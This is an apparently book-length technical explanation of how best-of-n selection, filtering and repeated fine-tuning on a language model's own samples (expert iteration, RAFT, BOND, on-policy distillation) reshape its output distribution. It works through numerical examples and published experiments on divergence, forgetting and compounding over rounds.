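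They also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no single response has a probability above δ. For n = 4 that is 24δ, so the formula is accurate to within 0.01 nats as long as no response has a probability above about 1 in 2,400. A paragraph of ordinary prose will usually meet this condition, but a short factual answer will not. When they tested Google's Gemma 9B on individual prompts, the formula already had a large error at n = 20 for questions like "What is the capital of France?"

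The *win rate* is easier to interpret than nats. It is the share of comparisons in which the selector rates a best-of-n response above one drawn directly from the original model, with a tie counted as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that this share is at most n/(n + 1). Each of the n + 1 samples in a comparison is equally likely to be the best, so the response drawn directly wins at least one time in n + 1. With four candidates, the maximum win rate is therefore 80%. Ties lower the win rate. In the example, 59% of comparisons are A against A, and the win rate is 62%.

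The following figures are for the same three responses and different numbers of candidates:

| n | A | B | C | Actual KL | KL formula | Actual win rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 55% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.304 | 0.039 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 62% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.556 | 0.096 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 78% | 91% |
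| 100 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 98% | 99% |

B's probability rises at first because B beats the very common A, peaks at about 0.71 when n is 25, and then falls once C starts to appear regularly.

Whether best-of-n makes efficient use of a given amount of KL divergence depends on what the developer wants to improve. Beirami and colleagues found that its win rate was close to the best that any method could achieve at the same divergence. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is statistically optimal for win rate, under mild conditions on the model and the reward model. Earlier theoretical work had found it suboptimal when measured by average true reward.

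Average reward can give a different answer, because best-of-n uses the order of the rewards and ignores their size. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n ignores the fact that the third reward is five times the second, and its average reward stays clearly below the best achievable at the same divergence until n reaches about 50. Win rate is the more relevant measure if the developer trusts the order of the rewards more than their size, which seems reasonable for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons.

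### Pass/fail filters

When the selector only accepts or rejects candidates, as a proof checker does, selection produces the target distribution described earlier for ReST-EM. If a random sample passes with probability s, selection divides each passing response's original probability by s. In the first round, the result is the base policy conditioned on passing.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes this distribution as the ideal target for training on checkable problems. It has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy of any distribution that always passes. Filtering alone also doesn't favour one correct solution over another.

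Suppose the filter accepts B and C and rejects A. The pass rate s is 0.10, so B's probability rises to 0.90 and C's to 0.10. According to Beirami and colleagues, such a filter has a divergence of log(1/s), here 2.30 nats, and a win rate of 1 − s/2, here 95%. Both are far higher than the values for best-of-four.

C has now gained a factor of ten. This is possible despite the limit of n, even if the developer drew only four candidates, because the filter discards whole prompts. For a thousand prompts like this one, with four candidates each, best-of-four selects about 656 A's, 304 B's and 39 C's. A filter that keeps one passing candidate per prompt, chosen at random, selects about 310 B's and 34 C's, and nothing for the remaining 656 prompts. The filter selects no more C's than best-of-four does, but they make up a larger share because the A's are gone.

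The filter also changes the mix of prompts. With four candidates, a prompt with a pass rate of 80% almost always contributes at least one example, while one with a pass rate of 10% does so only 34% of the time. If the developer keeps every passing candidate, the easier prompt contributes eight times as many examples on average, which is why ReST-EM capped the number per problem.

For the same reason, an average pass rate can greatly overstate how often selection will find a correct response. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Selection chooses among responses to the same prompt, so a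 high pass rate on other prompts doesn't help when all the candidates fail.

Beirami and colleagues also compared filtering with best-of-n at equal divergence. When responses are individually rare, best-of-four has a divergence of 0.64 nats and a win rate of 80%. A filter with the same divergence would accept the top 53% of responses and win only 74% of comparisons, so best-of-n changes the model less for a given improvement. Filtering takes less computation, however. This filter needs fewer than two samples on average to find an acceptable response, and a stricter filter that needs four on average has a win rate of 87.5%.

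Real checks sometimes accept wrong answers. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct response when the selector picks at random among the accepted ones:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Here s is the chance that a sample is accepted, and a is the chance that it is both accepted and correct. The first factor is the precision of the check, which doesn't change with n. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. If a model is right 10% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, then a is 0.09 and s is 0.135. The chance of picking a correct response is then 29% with four candidates. It can't exceed 67% however many the developer draws, because a third of the responses that pass are wrong. A check that makes few errors can still have poor precision if the model is usually wrong.

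### Selectors that choose with noise

People don't always pick the response they would prefer on reflection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which ordinary users choose. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each prompt, and the user can ask for one in higher resolution. Those chosen pictures went into a public dataset, JourneyDB, which developers can use to train new models.

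Ferbach and colleagues model the user's choice with a standard formula from psychology and economics. Given K candidates x₁ to x_K with rewards r(x₁) to r(x_K), the chance of picking candidate k is

exp(r(x_k)) ÷ [exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))]

When two candidates' rewards differ by 1, the user picks the better one 73% of the time. When they differ by 3, the user picks it 95% of the time. Users make fewer mistakes when the gap is large, so the size of the rewards matters, unlike in strict best-of-n.

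The probability of a response x among the picks is its original probability times a multiplier:

H(x) = the average of K × exp(r(x)) ÷ [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_{K−1}))]

The average is over random draws of the K − 1 other samples from the model that x is compared with. The fraction is always less than 1, so the multiplier is always less than K. The limit of n therefore holds for noisy choosers too.

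In the A/B/C example, let the rewards rise in equal steps from A to B to C, with four candidates as before. A larger step means a more reliable chooser:

| Reward step | Prefers B to A | A | B | C | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.815 | 0.158 | 0.027 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.692 | 0.269 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| Strict best-of-four | 100% | 0.656 | 0.304 | 0.039 | 0.22 |

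A chooser who picks at random leaves the original distribution unchanged, while one who always picks the best response produces best-of-n sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses the same rule but replaces human error with a temperature, which can be adjusted to move smoothly between the two.

Noise also limits what a developer gains from drawing more candidates. With a strict selector, C's probability approaches 1 as n grows. Ferbach and colleagues show that with a noisy selector, the distribution approaches a limit in which each response's probability is proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)). With a reward step of 1, that limit is 0.74 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.06 for C. Even a user choosing among a million candidates would pick A about three quarters of the time, because most of the candidates would be A's and the user could mistakenly pick any of them.

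*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the divergence in this setting. The divergence is at most log(n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R))), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, on a scale that already accounts for the noise. As n grows, the bound approaches R. In the example R is 2, so no number of candidates could move the policy by more than 2 nats in one round.

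With only two candidates, the effect of noise is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a fraction p of the model's responses have some desirable feature, and the chooser picks the response with the feature over one without it with probability q. Among the picks, the fraction becomes

p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

If the chooser is right with probability q, the shift is 2q − 1 times as large as it would be with a perfect chooser. If half of the responses have the feature, a perfect chooser raises that to 75%, and one who is right 80% of the time raises it to 65%.

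An accuracy of about 80% may be realistic for people. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated the task three days later. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Someone who picks their true favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also repeat 68% of their choices. This calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard, but participants repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones. Experts don't seem to agree with each other much more often than these participants agreed with themselves. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on which of two research reports was better 71.4% of the time, though some of their disagreement must reflect differences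 in taste.

Noise of this kind slows the shift without changing its direction, and the developer can offset some of it with a majority vote of several judges. Voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. When judges share a mistake, voting doesn't correct it, and selection moves probability towards the responses that benefit from it.

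## Imitation: what fine-tuning on the picks teaches

Selection determines the training set, but the model doesn't change until it is fine-tuned on that set. Ideally, fine-tuning would teach the model to match the selected distribution, extend the same improvement to similar prompts and leave its other abilities unchanged, but ordinary fine-tuning does this only roughly.

### The loss

A *loss* is a number that training tries to reduce. For a selected set D, it is

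loss = −Σ log p(y | x), summed over the prompts x and kept responses y in D

where p(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to y. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. A kept response with three tokens of probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.10, most of which comes from the least likely token.

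The model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The *gradient* is the direction of change that increases the loss fastest, so training pushes the logits the opposite way. It raises the kept token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

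Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the kept response uses the third. A step of size 1 changes the logits by −0.6, −0.3 and +0.9, and the probabilities become 41%, 28% and 31%. If the kept response uses the first token instead, the logits change by only +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1, and the probabilities become 74%, 18% and 7%. If it uses a token that already has a probability of 99%, the probabilities hardly change.

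### The link to policy gradients

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the policy's average reward, which for one prompt is

J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y)

over all possible responses. The gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, so

∇J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y) × ∇log p(y | x)

This is an average over the policy's own responses, known as the *policy gradient*, and REINFORCE estimates it from n samples. If every response that passes has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the failures drop out, leaving

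∇J ≈ (1/n) × Σ ∇log p(y | x), summed over the kept samples

Apart from the constant, this update is the same as that of fine-tuning on the kept samples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, call the method "1–0 Reinforce". *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that even GRPO with pass/fail rewards comes close to repeated fine-tuning on filtered samples, with wrong answers included as negative examples.

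Best-of-n selection also fits this description if a response's reward is its chance of beating the other n − 1 candidates. With four candidates, that chance is 0.125 for a median response and 0.97 for one at the 99th percentile.

Fine-tuning on the picks matches a policy gradient exactly only for the first step. After that, the samples come from an older version of the policy. A policy gradient would correct for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, while plain fine-tuning keeps every weight at 1. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on filtered samples from a fixed distribution still raises a lower bound on the average reward. The proof replaces each ratio u with 1 + log u, which is never larger. The two are equal when u is 1, but when a kept response has become five times as likely, 1 + log u is only 2.6. The longer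 a developer trains on one batch, the less closely the two objectives agree.

### What discarding failures leaves out

Fine-tuning discards the failures, so it lowers their probability only indirectly. With unlimited fresh samples, penalising failures directly would not change the direction of the update. The average of ∇log p over a policy's own responses is zero because probabilities sum to one, so giving failures a reward of −1 instead of 0 only doubles the size of the average update.

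In practice the methods differ, because training uses only a few samples per prompt and often takes several steps on each batch. If all four candidates for a prompt fail, fine-tuning has nothing to train on for that prompt, while REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 makes all four less likely. If all four pass, fine-tuning makes all four more likely. Under GRPO the prompt has no effect in either case, because GRPO subtracts the prompt's average reward from each candidate's reward, leaving zero.

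Pushing down the probability of failures has its own risks. A failure's log-probability can fall without limit, so training on old samples can fail badly. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing failures gives the objective an upper limit, and attributes the stability of methods such as STaR and ReST to this. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a badly placed downward push can also affect the model's predictions on other examples.

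In the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, discarding the failures lowered accuracy only slightly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average accuracy started at 13.1%. RAFT raised it to 25.9%, their corrected version (RAFT++) to 27.6%, PPO to 26.9% and GRPO to 28.4%. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 reached only 24.2%, so using the failures in this way gave a worse result than ignoring them.

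Xiong and colleagues then removed different groups of prompts from REINFORCE's training to find out why GRPO outperforms it. Removing prompts for which the model gave only wrong answers brought by far the largest gain. Removing prompts with only correct answers did little, and so did GRPO's practice of dividing rewards by their standard deviation. They conclude that most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE comes from ignoring the prompts with only wrong answers. RAFT ignores those prompts too, which helps explain why it performs nearly as well as GRPO.

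RAFT++ led GRPO early in training, but its progress slowed at about iteration 100 and it lost the lead. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to falling *entropy*, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it favours a few. In both models, entropy fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO, and progress slowed once entropy had settled at a low level. Concentrating on solutions that work raises accuracy quickly at first, but later the policy rarely samples a new line of reasoning, so the selector has few new solutions to keep.

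They tested the explanation by raising the limit on how much RAFT++ can increase a token's probability. It normally stops raising the probability of a token in a kept response once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, and they changed this to 1.28 times. In the Llama model, entropy stabilised and accuracy improved in the later stages. This supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the higher limit also allows larger updates.

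Zhu and colleagues saw the same early rise and plateau when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct samples. Its single-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 63.2% to 74.1%, compared with 76.3% for GRPO. They also trained Qwen3-4B, which scores 94.5% on the same test in its "thinking" mode, with that mode off. GRPO raised its accuracy to 93.9%, but training only on correct samples brought no improvement. Training on correct samples alone may therefore be a poor way to bring out an ability that a model has but rarely uses in its ordinary answers.

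### Traits that travel with the selected one

The loss includes every token of a kept response. If the selector keeps an answer because it is short, fine-tuning also reinforces its greeting, its choice of units and any mistake it contains. If a kept solution makes a mistake and then corrects it, fine-tuning reinforces the mistake as well as the correction.

On average, a trait other than the one being selected for becomes more common only if it is more common among the kept responses than among all responses. Suppose half of a model's answers pass a correctness test, and the model uses bullet points in 30% of the passing answers and 20% of the failing ones. Bullet points then appear in 25% of all its answers but 30% of the selected ones, so training increases their use even though the test doesn't measure formatting.

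Chance can have the same effect. If bullet points are unrelated to correctness, the expected share of selected answers that use them is 25%, but in a set of 100 answers the actual share will typically differ from that by about four percentage points. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce this random difference too. A larger selected set reduces the random difference, but not the effect of a real association.

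Length also affects how much each response counts. RAFT's loss is a sum over tokens, so a 200-token response has four times as many terms as a 50-token one, and its style has more influence. RAFT++ divides each response's loss by its length, which gives long and short responses equal weight.

Style seems to be one of the first things that fine-tuning changes. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on text from specialised fields, then tested them on passages in which ChatGPT had varied the topic, style or facts separately. The models' preferences for topic and style shifted a lot, but they learned facts slowly. The training text came from outside the models, but fine-tuning on selected responses uses the same loss, so a model probably picks up the style of those responses easily too.

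### How the change spreads to other prompts

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others. Suppose that in a very small model, the log-odds of a short answer are s + a for a cooking question and s + b for a gardening question. The weights s, a and b start at zero, so both questions get short answers half of the time. Training on a short answer to the cooking question raises s and a by the same amount, say 0.5 each. The chance of a short answer rises to 73% for cooking and, because s is shared, to 62% for gardening, even though the training set had no gardening questions.

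*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a general formula for this effect by Ren and Sutherland. When a model takes one training step on prompt x, the change in its log-probabilities for the next token after another prompt x′ is approximately

−η × A × K × G

Here η is the step size, and G is the gap between the model's current prediction for x and the training example. K measures how much a weight change that affects the logits for x also affects those for x′. A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. If the two prompts use the network in similar ways, K is large, and what the model learns from x also changes its answer to x′. If K is close to zero, the answer to x′ stays about the same.

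This spread to other questions makes expert iteration useful, since a developer wants better answers to questions that users haven't asked yet. It can also carry over unwanted content. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* offers it as a possible explanation for one kind of hallucination, in which a fine-tuned model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another.

### Why a model's own samples disturb less

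A model samples likely tokens more often than unlikely ones, so most tokens in its own responses have a high probability and cause small updates. Text from a person or another model contains more tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, and each of them causes a large update.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes this in terms of policy gradients, where training on outside text works as though each response earned a reward of one divided by its probability. Suppose the model would sample a response about once in a thousand draws. If a developer puts that response in the training set, the model learns from it on every pass through the data. To have the same effect through sampling, the response would need a reward of 1,000.

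In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models forget when they learn from different sources. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or reaching a target number by arithmetic. After each run, they tested the model on the other tasks, along with a mathematics test and two safety tests.

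One version of each model trained on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Another trained on its own correct answers, selected from five samples per prompt that the researchers drew once, before training. A third used GRPO, which draws new samples at every step. For the two smallest models, average accuracy on the other tasks fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

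| Model and training task | Outside text | Own samples, drawn once | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

On average, samples that the model drew once did only a little better than outside text, and they did worse in three of the six cases. Training a model on its own output is apparently not enough to protect its other abilities.

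Drawing new samples helped much more. Chen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models on new samples drawn at the start of each *epoch* (one pass through the training prompts), which is effectively expert iteration. On the two tasks they tried, instructions and general knowledge, the models learned at least about as much as they did from outside text and forgot at most slightly more than they did under GRPO.

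Training on outside text can cause drastic forgetting. In a test of ordinary conversation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially had a win rate of 41.6% against GPT-4. Its win rate fell to zero after arithmetic training on outside text, but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same task.

Shenfeld and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by separating the effect of training on fresh samples from the effect of learning from wrong answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on chemistry questions with four methods and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which both use fresh samples, caused about equally little forgetting, even though 1–0 Reinforce ignores wrong answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on outside text caused more, as did SimPO, which learns from wrong answers but takes all its examples from outside.

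Their explanation is that training on fresh samples finds, among all the policies that solve the new task, one with a small KL divergence from the original. In their language-model experiments, this divergence, measured on the new task, accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-classification task, they could calculate the nearest perfect solution exactly, and ordinary fine-tuning on examples from it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends on the distribution the model ends up with, and that fresh samples are one way to keep it close to the original.

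Chen and colleagues found a looser connection between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. When the smallest Llama model trained on general knowledge, for instance, its own samples caused less divergence than outside text did but more forgetting.

Fine-tuning a model on its own responses can harm it even without any selection. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 blog post from Thinking Machines Lab, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered responses to a broad set of chat prompts. In theory the average update is zero, but the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model, and the remaining samples no longer match the model being trained.

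These experiments support small updates and frequent resampling. They don't directly cover versions of expert iteration that restart from the original model each round and train it on samples from a later model. By the third or fourth round, those samples may be fairly far from the original model's distribution.

### Best-of-n distillation

Fine-tuning on the best of n samples is one way to train a policy to match the best-of-n distribution. In *BOND*, Sessa and colleagues start from their formula for that distribution and ask which measure of distance training should reduce. KL divergence gives two choices, because its value depends on the order of the policies.

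The *forward* divergence averages over responses from the best-of-n distribution, so reducing it amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the selected samples, as in RAFT. Reducing the *backward* divergence, which averages over responses from the policy being trained, amounts to a policy gradient on the log-percentile reward that best-of-n maximises.

A model that could copy the target exactly would end up in the same place either way. The choice matters when the copy is imperfect. Suppose the target gives two good answers 49.5% each and a bad answer 1%:

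| Policy | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Bad answer | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| Concentrated | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward divergence favours the first policy because it covers both good answers, even though it gives the bad one 40% of the time. Backward divergence favours the second policy, which almost always gives a good answer, but nearly always the same one.

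BOND minimises a weighted average of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence. Sessa and colleagues tested it on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, using a T5 language model and a reward model that checks whether the article supports the summary. With best-of-eight as the target, they compared forward divergence alone, backward divergence alone and an equal mixture. Only the mixture lowered both divergences, and it raised the percentile of the summaries about as much as backward divergence did. Forward divergence alone, which amounts to imitating the selected samples, was the slowest of the three to gain reward in this test.

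The practical version, J-BOND, needs three samples per prompt. Two come from an *anchor*, a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights, and the policy imitates the better of them. The third comes from the policy itself and receives a reward of −log 16 if it is worse than both anchor samples, and zero otherwise. The value −log 16 makes the average reward correct for a median response, which is worse than both anchor samples a quarter of the time. Its average reward is therefore −log 16 ÷ 4 = log 0.5, the logarithm of its percentile. Google used J-BOND to train several of its open Gemma models. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) still consider repeated best-of-n distillation to require too much computation, and propose an approximation that requires less and matched or beat J-BOND in their tests.

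### On-policy distillation

A selector gives one verdict on a whole response, which doesn't show where the response went wrong. On-policy distillation keeps the model's own samples but has a stronger model, the *teacher*, grade every token. The reward for each token is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

where the *student* is the model in training. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +1.4. When the two models agree, the reward is zero. On average, this training reduces the backward KL divergence from the teacher.

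Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed naturally from the earlier reasoning.

Detailed grading lets a model learn with much less compute. The developers of Qwen3, quoted by Thinking Machines Lab, reported that reinforcement learning raised a model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Fu, Huang and colleagues note in *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD* that by 2026 several developers of reasoning models had reported using on-policy distillation or close variants.

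In an extreme example of learning that spreads between prompts, Thinking Machines Lab trained a student model on 5,120 of its own answers to a single calculus problem, with a teacher that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. The student's AIME score came close to the teacher's.

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the same model. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought the score back up to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

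Expert iteration needs only a way to rank responses, while on-policy distillation needs a teacher model that already behaves as the developer wants. Both depend on what the student samples, since a teacher can't grade a solution the student never attempts. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned its mathematics student on 400,000 outside examples before the teacher began grading.

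## Repetition: why a few rounds can change behaviour so much

In the A/B/C example, one round of best-of-four raises the probability of the best response from 1% to only 3.9%. The next round multiplies that 3.9%, so the effect compounds.

### The compounding rule

If you split 16 samples from the base policy into four groups of four, the best of the four group winners is also the best of all 16. So if fine-tuning teaches a model to produce group winners, sampling that model four times and keeping the best is equivalent to best-of-16 on the base policy. In general, as Sessa and colleagues point out, M rounds of best-of-n equal a single round of best-of-nᴹ on the base policy. This holds if fine-tuning copies the selected distribution perfectly and the selector ranks responses the same way in every round.

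The rule also follows from the best-of-n formula. One round replaces F(y), the chance that a random sample is no better than y, with F(y)ⁿ. Another round raises the result to the power n again. With n = 4, the example develops as follows:

| Rounds | Equivalent n | A | B | C | KL from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 65.6% | 30.4% | 3.9% | 0.22 |
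| 2 | 16 | 18.5% | 66.6% | 14.9% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.1% | 52.4% | 47.4% | 2.75 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 92.4% | 4.17 |

C nearly quadruples in each round while it is rare, then grows more slowly as fewer A and B responses remain for it to replace. B becomes more common at first because it beats A, then declines once C is common enough to beat it. A developer who stopped after two rounds might well conclude that the selector favours B.

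Four rounds take 16 samples per prompt, while a single round with the same effect would take 256. Sessa and colleagues give this saving as one reason to run several rounds with a small n. Another is that when n is large, small errors in estimating a response's percentile cause large errors in its target probability.

When individual responses are rare, the KL formula for nᴹ candidates is roughly M × log n − 1. Each round after the first therefore adds about log n nats, or 1.39 for n = 4. When Sessa and colleagues trained Gemma 7B with J-BOND, the divergence from the starting model also grew linearly.

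The same arithmetic works for a trait that varies by degree. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers to the egg question are normally distributed, with a mean of 120 words and a standard deviation of 30. If the selector keeps the shortest of four, the median length falls to 90 words after one round, then to 68, 51 and 37 over the next three. The steps shrink because selection also makes the lengths more uniform. If fine-tuning instead made the answers shorter without narrowing the spread, each round would remove about 30 words, and the median would be 30 after three rounds. So real training could in principle change the model faster than the rule implies.

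The effect of a pass/fail filter doesn't compound in this way. If a model imitated the passing responses perfectly, every sample in the next round would pass, and filtering again would change nothing. Later rounds help because imitation isn't perfect, and because a model that solves more problems produces passing responses to prompts that had none before.

### How close training comes to the rule

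Sessa and colleagues tested repetition on their news summariser. In some runs, the target was the best of two or four samples from a policy that they replaced with the latest one every 1,000 training steps. In others, it stayed fixed at the best of n samples from the original policy, where n was 4, 8 or 16. The reward levelled off early with a fixed target, sooner for smaller n, but kept rising with a moving target, faster for four samples than for two. At the same KL divergence, both kinds of run had reached nearly the same reward percentile, as they should if repeating a small n follows the same path as one large n. However, their method, BOND, combines imitation with a policy gradient, so the experiment did not test plain fine-tuning.

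Plain fine-tuning seems to fall well short of this rule. In the proof-shortening experiment by Gu and colleagues, three rounds of best-of-four should have matched best-of-64, but a single attempt by the trained model did worse than the original model's best of 32. The loop also reused shortened proofs from round to round, an advantage the rule doesn't include. Part of the shortfall probably comes from testing on proofs that were not in the training set.

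RAFT fell further behind, since with eight candidates, roughly ten or more rounds closed only about 80% of the gap that one perfectly imitated round would have closed fully. Its rounds were small, and the number of rounds is evidently not very informative unless we also know how much the model learned in each one.

### Noisy selectors and the spread of rewards

Repetition also makes up for a selector's mistakes. A chooser who prefers B to A only 73% of the time can raise C to no more than 6% in one round, even with unlimited candidates. With many candidates, each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r), where r is its reward, and then rescales the total to one. After t rounds, the multiplier is exp(t × r). Ferbach and colleagues prove the one-round step in their Lemma 2.1 and observe that t rounds produce exactly the policy that maximises

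average reward − (1/t) × KL divergence from the base policy

This is the usual objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a penalty of 1/t on divergence from the starting model. One nat of divergence cancels one unit of reward after one round and a quarter of a unit after four, so stopping early has the same effect as choosing a stronger penalty.

Multiplying the reward by t has the same effect as making the chooser more reliable. Four rounds with the 73% chooser change the model as much as one round with a chooser who prefers B to A 98% of the time. The chooser's random mistakes differ from one choice to the next, so they average out. A consistent bias is part of r, so it compounds too.

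Their Lemma 2.2 concerns the size of each step. With K candidates and a highest possible reward of r_max,

average of exp(r) after the round ≥ average before it + (K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) ÷ exp(r_max)

The variance measures how much the model's responses differ in reward. If they all have the same reward, the selector has nothing to work with. The lemma gives a minimum, and the true gain can be much larger. In the A/B/C example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and four candidates, it guarantees a gain of 0.06, and the actual gain is about 0.22. With very many candidates the gain is exactly the variance divided by the current average, which gives these figures:

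| Round | Variance before | Gain in average exp(r) | A after | B after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 2.53 | 1.46 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 3 | 6.68 | 2.09 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| 4 | 6.87 | 1.30 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 3.39 | 0.52 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% |

Behaviour changes slowly while nearly every response is A, fastest when good and bad responses are both common, and slowly again when nearly every response is C.

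In published experiments the first round often brings the largest gain, as it did for Gu and colleagues and for *OptProver*. This fits the same arithmetic if the behaviour was already fairly common. With best-of-four, a top-ranked behaviour that starts at 30% rises to 76% after one round and 99.7% after two. One that starts at 1% gains three percentage points in the first round and 45 in the fourth.

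Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the lemmas with an image generator trained on ten kinds of object. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images, and a simulated noisy chooser kept 2,500. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the image showed an aeroplane. The average reward rose steadily until almost all the generated images showed aeroplanes.

### Why so little information is enough

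Choosing one of n candidates conveys at most log₂ n bits of information, or two bits when n is four. This is equivalent to saying that one round can multiply a probability by at most n, since multiplying a probability by four takes two bits. Raising C from 1% to certainty takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so it needs at least 3.3 rounds of best-of-four. Specifying Patel's nine-word sentence from scratch, given its probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, would take about 135 bits. A selector needs far fewer because the model has already written the sentence and the selector only has to choose it.

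The selector's choices over four rounds on a thousand prompts convey at most 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information fine-tuning can store by training models on random tokens, and found a capacity of 3.95 bits per parameter when all the weights could change. At that rate, about 2,000 of a model's billions of parameters could store every choice the selector made. Most of those bits would also be redundant. For example, if the selector keeps the shortest answer to every question, the thousandth choice adds almost nothing to what the first hundred showed.

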